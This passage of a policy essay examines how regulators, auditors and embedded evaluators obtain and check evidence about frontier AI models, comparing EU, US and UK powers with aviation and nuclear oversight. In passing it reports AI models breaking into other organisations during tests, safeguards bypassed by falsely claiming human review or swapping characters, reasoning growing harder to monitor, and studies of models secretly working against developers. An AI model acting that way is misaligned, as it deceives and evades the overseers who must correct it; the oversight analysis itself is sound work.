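### The European Union

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over AI models of any Western authority discussed here. It has been able to use them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

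Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, plus any further information needed to judge whether the provider complies. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate a serious risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It may ask for access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including the source code. That wording arguably covers a version without filters, though a provider might dispute this.

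Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act terms these "requests", Article 101 allows the Commission to fine providers that refuse them, withhold access to a model, or give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* ("Brussels demands information from OpenAI and Anthropic over AI attacks").

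The Commission sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent outside evaluations, and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks about compliance.

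The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October it emerged that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations during tests that summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Article 91 has the practical advantage of letting the Office follow an inadequate disclosure with a legal demand.

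Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test involving an unreleased model. But the Commission maintains that providers' safety duties cover a model's whole life cycle. A provider that disputes a request on this ground could delay the evidence for a long time. Providers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

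Articles 91 to 93 don't mention entering a provider's offices or interviewing its staff, although the EU's Digital Services Act provides for both in investigations of large platforms. The Commission also needs somewhere to run its evaluations. In September it was still building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

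### California and New York

California relies more on publication. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Such a company must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its model weights, responds to incidents and uses outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and describes how far outside evaluators took part.

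The state's Office of Emergency Services, but not the public, receives incident reports and summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its own models. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. They are one of the best features of the law because they cover models that no customer has seen, over which the EU's authority is in doubt. But SB 53 gives the Office no power to demand the logs behind the summaries or to test a model.

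The Attorney General enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company violates the law by failing to follow its own framework or by making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. This makes voluntary promises in the framework legally binding. If the photo service were large enough and had promised in its framework to run a fresh test before each release, skipping the test would be a violation. Proving a violation would be much harder if the service had promised only "appropriate testing".

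The state needs evidence from inside the company to prove a violation. The law protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and the Attorney General can issue subpoenas in an investigation. But California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little beyond public information, so even a subpoena can lead to a long dispute before a company hands over any logs.

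The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, examined California's SB 53 after the law's first year. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see the law as a response to a dilemma. Governments may lock in bad policies if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for evidence. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies are supposed to verify the companies' claims. This lets California learn which practices work before making any compulsory.

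Trust is more developed than verification in California's approach. Singer and colleagues conclude that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They also say the state still has to decide some basic matters, including how detailed a framework must be, which will largely determine what the Attorney General can enforce.

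Verification also depends on having people who can interpret the evidence, and the state has to recruit them from the same small group of specialists as the companies it oversees. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI.

New York's RAISE Act mainly adds a permanent office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with the office, which can write further rules. The department supervises banks and insurers, so its staff have experience examining companies' records. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version of the bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators removed the ban. New York will therefore receive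 evidence about a dangerous model but have no power under the Act to keep it off the market.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

The federal government tests only the models that companies choose to give it, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

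These agreements can produce better technical evidence than a legal demand for documents. Developers sometimes give testers versions with reduced safeguards, so they can see what the model itself can do. In earlier work with Anthropic, testers got past safety mechanisms by falsely claiming that a person had reviewed a request, or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses. A company has good reason to cooperate with such testing because it learns about flaws before its customers do.

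The arrangement is much weaker when the evidence might delay a profitable release, because the company can refuse to take part. The centre's position in the government is also fragile. It has no permanent legal standing, and one director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. By late November, the American counterpart of Britain's testing institute was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for CAISI. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

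### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more money but no more power. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, but it cannot compel companies to share a model and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

In 2024, MPs found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models, even though developers had agreed to early access at a summit in November 2023, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. In 2026, Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Other regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to prevent a release that poses an unacceptable risk, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

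The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, which identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. Several concern evidence. Nobody has a statutory right of access to models, developers don't have to prove safety before release, no independent body has to verify their claims, and incident reporting is voluntary. Even if AISI found something alarming, no authority would have a clear power to stop the model. Britain also has not defined which risks are acceptable.

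The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises its main proposals:

- A new regulator, separate from AISI, could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and tests, block a release, or suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.
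- Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give evaluators meaningful access. Any material change to a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.
- Developers would have to report incidents and near misses, and employees would get protected channels for raising concerns.
- Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, using technical evidence from AISI, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

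Keeping AISI separate from the regulator is sensible because companies may show a research institute more if it cannot punish them, much as pilots trusted NASA more than the FAA. But the regulator would then need its own evidence, or a rule about what AISI must pass on, and a strict rule would weaken the trust that the separation is meant to protect.

Jurisdiction is a harder problem because, as the committee acknowledges, American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Britain could still require evidence from companies that want to sell there, as the EU does, but its market is smaller, so a company might prefer to delay a British launch. A ban on British sales also wouldn't stop a company from running a dangerous experiment in California.

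The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave a first response when he appeared before senior MPs on 30 November. He proposed four principles for an international agreement: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and keeping AI a force for good. He also suggested that experts who check developers could work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told him that the principles echoed the committee's report.

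The committee asked for legal powers. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. It also announced a cabinet committee on AI and said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. AISI already evaluates models for companies that accept its help, so the offer does little about companies that decline it.

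### The same powers in aviation and nuclear power

The table compares what each authority can do. California's column covers SB 53 and the Attorney General's ordinary powers of investigation.

| Power | FAA | NRC | EU AI Office | California | CAISI and AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See internal documents | Yes | Yes | Yes, on request | Receives summaries; can subpoena more | By agreement |
| Test the product | Yes, including in flight | Yes, by inspection and by watching the operator's tests | Yes, under the conditions in Article 92 | Not under SB 53 | By agreement |
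| Enter the premises | Yes | Yes, and inspectors work there permanently | Not under Articles 91–93 | Not under SB 53 | By agreement |
| Question staff | Yes | Yes, in private if the inspector wishes | Not under Articles 91–93 | By subpoena | By agreement |
| Require approval before use | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Order a halt | Yes | Yes | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Only through a court | No |

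The requirement for approval affects how companies respond to all the others. An aircraft manufacturer that withholds a test report delays its own certificate, so it has a reason to answer quickly and completely. An AI provider can sell its model while the AI Office waits for an answer, so it benefits from delay unless the Office is willing to fine it.

Surprise inspections also matter. Under NRC rules, an operator's employees may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. A formal request from the AI Office comes with reasons and a deadline, which gives a company time to prepare. That is fair when the request is for documents, but it is a poor way to find out whether anyone responds to alerts overnight.

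A regulator with strong powers can still miss evidence it needs because it doesn't know to ask for it. The FAA could have demanded Boeing's reassessment of MCAS, but key certification engineers didn't know the system had changed. An AI regulator has the same problem if it learns about new models and safeguards only from what providers choose to tell it. This is a good reason to require a record of every change, which officials can search without already knowing what they are looking for.

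### Who decides what counts as safe?

Even with full access, a regulator would need to know what to compare the evidence with. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that access is necessary but not enough, because providers still define "safe", choose what counts as a conclusive test and decide when to stop testing. The EU Code specifies the stages at which providers should disclose information but leaves them much of the choice about what is relevant.

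Two of her examples come from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a task in a test of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI could not tell whether the model was unable or unwilling to do it, and it counted the refusal as a success at the task. This risks overstating the danger, which is safer than understating it, but OpenAI still had to choose which error to risk. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It still released the model, relying mainly on the model's alignment, and said it would accept no further loss of monitorability. More testing could measure the loss precisely but not settle whether it was acceptable.

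Her third example is Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI, days before promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company. She writes that either decision could have been made in good faith, but that safety shouldn't depend on a company's good faith.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's lifecycle where providers make such judgements. At each point, the provider would have to record what it decided and why. The Office could compare companies' decisions and question the outliers, but it would not prescribe the answer. Since all three examples come from public documents, the Office could begin without waiting for new disclosures.

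This would help most where providers differ. If they all accepted the same loss of monitorability, no provider would stand out, and the Office would need its own standard before it could object. Martino Lena considers fixed standards too optimistic for a technology that changes so fast. The Commons committee disagrees and wants elected ministers to set the limits.

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Tom Duff Gordon, one of the company's policy chiefs, told MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. The decision was costly, and he offered it as proof that OpenAI takes safety seriously. But OpenAI itself decided how much refusal was enough. If it had set a lower standard, no American or British regulator could have required it to meet a higher one before release.

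Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, has said that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous, cash.ch reports. If this were a rule, it would penalise companies for candour, because a company that called the same system manageable could sell it.

Regulators could borrow a compromise from aviation. Aircraft manufacturers design and run most of their own tests, which is reasonable because they know the aircraft best. But the FAA sets the safety requirements and agrees with each manufacturer beforehand on how it will show that its aircraft meets them. An AI regulator that doesn't yet know the right threshold could at least require each provider to propose one, then accept or reject it before anyone sees the test results.

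The rule for when testing stops needs the same treatment. The photo service passes if its filters miss no more than one of 60,000 requests. A filter with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000, which is slightly too high, has about a 2% chance of passing. But if the provider can keep drawing new samples until one passes, the same filter has an even chance of passing within 40 attempts. The provider could then report only the passing run, and every figure in the report would be accurate. The AI Office could detect this now by using Article 91 to request the results of every run, including abandoned ones.

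## Who should check the evidence?

A regulator that obtains every test result still needs people who can interpret the results and have no stake in the conclusion. Older industries have drawn such people from the government, the company under review, its competitors and independent firms.

| Arrangement | Independence | Expertise | Access | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors on site | High: the regulator employs and assigns them | Good in established industries; hard to recruit for AI | Very wide | The regulator can order a halt |
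| Company staff acting for the regulator | Low: the company pays and promotes them | Very high | Widest of all | They can refuse approval in the regulator's name |
| Peer review by the industry | Moderate: companies depend on each other but share an interest in looking good | Very high | Wide, if companies trust the reviewers | Peer pressure, and sometimes insurance costs |
| Outside auditors and embedded evaluators | Depends on who chooses and pays them | High in a few organisations | Whatever the law or the contract allows | Usually only publication |

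### Government inspectors on site

The NRC began stationing resident inspectors at reactors in the late 1970s and extended the practice to every operating site after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Most sites have at least two. They watch plant staff at work, attend planning meetings and read the plant's list of faults, so they can notice when a repair keeps being delayed. The NRC normally moves them to another plant after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the staff, and it doesn't let them own shares in the companies they inspect. Fees from operators cover nearly all of the agency's budget, but an operator can't choose its inspectors or stop paying because it dislikes their findings.

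Inspectors on site can still miss things, and their agency can be slow to act. The NRC had resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio throughout the years that acid was eating into the reactor lid. In late 2001, NRC staff wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February. Its inspector general later found that the agency had done so largely to spare the operator the cost.

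In October 2026 Hungary circulated an informal paper calling for a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts, who could join a company's work on site during development and testing, assess the risks, and slow or stop a dangerous model. 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) reports that the science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, pressed the idea again on 1 December, arguing that companies' voluntary promises are not enough. The experts would be vetted and security-cleared in advance, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* ("The EU needs an intervention plan for serious incidents").

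If the team itself could stop a model, it would have more power than a resident inspector, who has to ask the NRC's managers to act. That would save time in an emergency, but a company would want a quick way to appeal. The larger obstacle is that most of the leading laboratories are in the United States, where EU officials can't enter an office without the company's consent or an agreement with the US government.

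Staffing would also be difficult. The EU's AI Office has more than 140 employees, just over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Teams of six at five companies would take about three quarters of that unit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Office has had trouble recruiting specialists, and that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that its safety and compliance units alone need at least 200 people.

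### Company staff acting for the regulator

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to do all its certification work, so it authorises manufacturers' engineers to act on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head, Dan Elwell, told Congress that doing all the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Boeing had about 1,500 people authorised to act for the FAA, overseen by an FAA office of about 45. These engineers review designs, witness tests and sign findings that a part meets the rules. They know the aircraft better than FAA officials do, but Boeing pays them and decides whether to promote them.

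After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress kept this system but changed its rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each engineer individually, whereas previously the company made the appointments. The engineers may talk directly to the FAA, and a manager who interferes with their work risks a civil penalty. Manufacturers must tell the agency about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA can't delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

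The Act also set up an expert panel to examine how manufacturers used their delegated powers. In 2024 the panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation had made it harder to put pressure on these engineers, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the ranking that determines who is laid off first.

An AI regulator could similarly deputise the people who review safety cases inside a laboratory. At OpenAI, several executives can already veto a training run, but they answer only to the company. A deputy would also have a duty to the regulator and a right to speak to it without permission. That right might matter a good deal. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information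 during an outside safety collaboration, and takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

Delegation, however, works only if the regulator can tell when a deputy is wrong. The FAA and its predecessors had certified aircraft for decades before they relied on company staff this heavily, and the FAA still failed to oversee the 737 MAX properly. No AI regulator has comparable experience.

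### Peer review after Three Mile Island

American reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends a team to each plant for a couple of weeks about every two years. Many of the reviewers are on loan from other operators, so a control-room supervisor from one company may spend the visit watching a control room at another. The team then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

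INPO cannot fine anyone, but operators have had other reasons to heed it. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to their belief that one more accident anywhere could finish the whole industry. At an annual meeting, INPO's president showed the chief executives every company's grade, and a bad one embarrassed its recipient in front of the people whose respect he most wanted. The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when setting premiums.

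These pressures worked much better when a regulator backed them. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years without much effect before the NRC shut it down in 1987. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter about the company's management, and the chief executive left within months.

David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, thinks AI companies should copy INPO. In the Los Angeles Times, he credits it with separating the work of learning about new risks, which it does itself, from imposing rules and penalties, which it leaves to others. The reactor operators also supplied the best experts, and he warns that review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than no review.

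The public has had to take much of this on trust, because INPO's reports are confidential. A campaign group sued to see the reports INPO had shared with the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep them secret.

AI companies would find peer review harder than nuclear operators did. In 1979 most electric utilities were regional monopolies, so they lost no business by showing a neighbour how to maintain a pump. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things worth a great deal to OpenAI. Victor accepts that few firms will lend key employees or risk their intellectual property, and suggests hiring permanent reviewers from the engineers who already worry about keeping AI under control. He is more pessimistic about the threat of regulation, because he thinks the American government can no longer intervene credibly. If he is right, an AI version of INPO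 would lack the regulatory threat that made INPO effective at Peach Bottom.

According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a body by early 2027, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Written standards would be useful, since auditors have few to check against, but INPO got its influence by visiting plants and grading them. The new body would need reviewers with a right to enter its members' laboratories, and some penalty for a bad grade. It would also need more members, since Meta and xAI aren't among the founders and Victor expects any scheme to fail if a large company stays outside.

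Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested in July that AI companies regulate themselves the way parts of the financial industry do. American stockbrokers, for example, fund a body that can fine or expel them, but a government commission has to approve its rules.

### What a full audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for outside checks. An auditor would verify a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use, because those models can also cause harm.

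Audits differ in how much an outsider should trust them, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is the best that existed in January 2026. Auditors examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- **AAL-2** gives them more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company.
- **AAL-3** covers a wider range of systems and processes, with fewer things taken on trust.
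- **AAL-4** is strict enough to rule out any deception by the company that would affect the conclusions.

At AAL-1, auditors of the photo-editing service might run their own requests through the filters and accept the company's word that the app uses the same ones. At AAL-2, they could read the original test logs and ask the manager why two misses were reclassified as harmless. At AAL-4, they would have to rule out a second set of logs and establish that the company hadn't given them a stricter filter than its customers got.

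Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons, and ask companies to run pilots. Auditors in 2026 can therefore catch carelessness and many kinds of exaggeration, but not a company that sets out to deceive them.

They also want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If the service replaced its filter a week after the audit, the audit's conclusion would no longer count. Things that change slowly, such as safety culture, would get periodic reviews, while software would continuously monitor things that change quickly.

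The paper has more than 40 authors, some of them from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might well do this auditing. That is a reason to look closely at the proposal's safeguards for independence, though not to dismiss it. The paper proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait for a period before moving between companies and auditors.

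Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model comes from accounting. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies.

### Does it matter who pays?

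The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, an Indian state that requires polluting factories to hire environmental auditors. In 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues published the results of a two-year experiment there. Where factories chose and paid their auditors as usual, the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, though the true figures were typically higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't, and the factories cut their pollution.

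The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. The problem is also worse for AI, because a lenient judgement would be harder to expose. A second inspector can remeasure a chimney, but two competent evaluators may disagree in good faith about whether a model's deception is serious.

METR does not accept payment for any of its risk assessments. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* ("Anthropic chooses METR to evaluate the Claude models"), Anthropic says that its evaluators must be independent and cannot, for example, own its shares or take its funding. An evaluator can meet those conditions and still have an interest in the result. One of Anthropic's evaluators, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which has a business that helps clients use Claude.

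### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI announced its first four agreements on 16 November, the day California sued it. The table compares these agreements with METR's role at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
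|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the company's risks, incidents and practices | Six people with office space, company laptops and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and questions; staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not because it is unfavourable |
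| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Intermediate versions of the model, records of its work and the monitors' alerts, for that run | Report to follow |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality and coverage of alignment tests done after training | Six weeks; selected models, test results and safety case documents; researchers whom OpenAI approves | Nothing public about models that only OpenAI uses |
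| Goodfire at OpenAI | Watch training runs and find faults by studying the models' internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the best of these. Its staff can examine the company's practices as well as its models, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters had reported earlier the same week that both companies wanted considerable control over what evaluators published, but Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. Anthropic still gives most evaluators weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's permission to publish.

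Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners that regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The access may be similar, but a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, and their agency can give the bank orders. Even that authority doesn't guarantee action. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its Federal Reserve supervisors when it failed in March 2023.

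OpenAI's agreements cover useful subjects. Apollo will test four claims that a safety case for a powerful model might depend on: that training did not reward subversion, that hard tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR may decide what to look for within its chosen run. OpenAI has also given up some control since the summer. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

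The access nevertheless falls well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages and can't approach whomever they like. OpenAI itself acknowledges in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the one METR proposed in October, when it wrote that evaluators should ideally get an employee's access to code and infrastructure. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of a team, and that it sets different terms for each evaluator. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

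Apollo can publish what it hears from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. Suppose an engineer says that a manager cancelled an alarming test before anyone recorded a result. There would be no log to check, so if OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limits its conclusions. Apollo must also send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) ("OpenAI will bring in outside researchers"). By contrast, an NRC inspector can question a plant's workers in private.

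thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators at OpenAI will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. A study of the model alone would not have revealed, for example, that staff were slow to stop the training run of 20 September. Transluce may get closer in early 2027, when it hopes to examine how test results affect decisions to release a model.

He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Help with debugging may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that writes mainly for the company's own researchers is doing a different job from an auditor.

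### Laws that create auditors

An early version of California's SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. Illinois' SB 315 requires outside audits of frontier developers.

Two other California bills deal with the auditors themselves. As first drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General license private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have had a defence in lawsuits over harm their models caused. That would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier, so the scheme would depend on the Attorney General's readiness to revoke licences. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state and meet standards of independence, and it would give the public a way to report their misconduct, but it would not by itself require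 any company to hire an auditor.

The federal government relies on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a promise with no legal force that Donald Trump called "morally binding". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI presented its November agreements as partly fulfilling the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI chose the auditors and negotiated what they would see, and nothing in the accord lets an official reject the result.

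### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Anthropic circulated a draft federal law that would make outside evaluation compulsory for the largest developers. These developers would also have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites Politico's report on the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, provided the fee didn't depend on the outcome.

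An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to inform the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The term would cover a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control will cause more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The department, and no other federal body, could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

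This would be a real advance on the accord, because evaluators would have a legal duty to report danger and a court could act on their findings. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. That bill would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

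The rule on fees is too weak. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on this year's verdict may still want to be hired again next year. The 72-hour reporting deadline is also less strict than it sounds, because it starts when the assessment ends. An evaluator that found something alarming in the first week of a three-month assessment could lawfully wait until the end to report it, whereas a reactor operator must report a serious event within hours.

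The threshold for suspension would also exclude most warnings. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents AI companies have disclosed so far have not caused widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. A judge could in principle act on the risk of a much worse later incident, but Commerce would have to show that it was imminent. By contrast, the FAA did not need a judge's approval or a known cause to ground the DC-10.

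There is a serious argument for involving a judge. In June, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks, and a company in dispute with an administration has reason to fear that officials will misuse a power to switch off its product. Courts can also issue emergency orders quickly. But legislators should know that the clause barring every other agency from suspending a model would protect Anthropic from another suspension like the one in June.

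The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. A federal system that the audited companies could pay for directly would replace Illinois' audits. In June, Anthropic wrote that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law. By that standard, the draft should override state rules only if it is strong enough.

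### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends its regulator to its own interests. George Stigler, who made the idea famous in 1971, argued that industries generally acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. Critics of AI regulation usually expect capture to produce heavy rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Anthropic's framework is a poor example of this because it covers only companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

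Capture could also produce rules that are too light, and the evidence for that is stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. Anthropic has drafted the law under which it would be evaluated, and OpenAI has published a guide for evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which it hopes will "help inform emerging standards". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm the company's claims about safety or add evidence to them. An auditor should also be able to refute those claims, or ask about something the company has made no claims about.

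The companies' best reply is that hardly anyone else knows how to check the evidence. The specialists who can judge whether a monitor would catch a deceptive model mostly work for the companies, used to work for them, or depend on them for access. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI. A regulator that excluded everyone with these ties would have very few people left, and they would probably miss more problems than they found. Companies also know from experience what tests cost and which ones models can cheat.

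This is a good reason to employ those specialists and listen to the companies, but not to let the companies choose which specialists examine them. A public body could keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign them to companies for a fixed term, and pay them from a levy on the industry, much as the NRC collects fees and assigns inspectors. METR could continue its current work at Anthropic, but Anthropic couldn't send it away. METR has so far protected its independence by refusing money for these assessments, so the levy would have to come without conditions on what METR may publish.

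A company might be less open with an evaluator it hadn't invited. Anthropic's staff may talk freely to METR partly because their employer encouraged them to, and no law can make people candid. But the companies that most need checking would never invite an evaluator.

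## How can exploitable details stay private without hiding failures?

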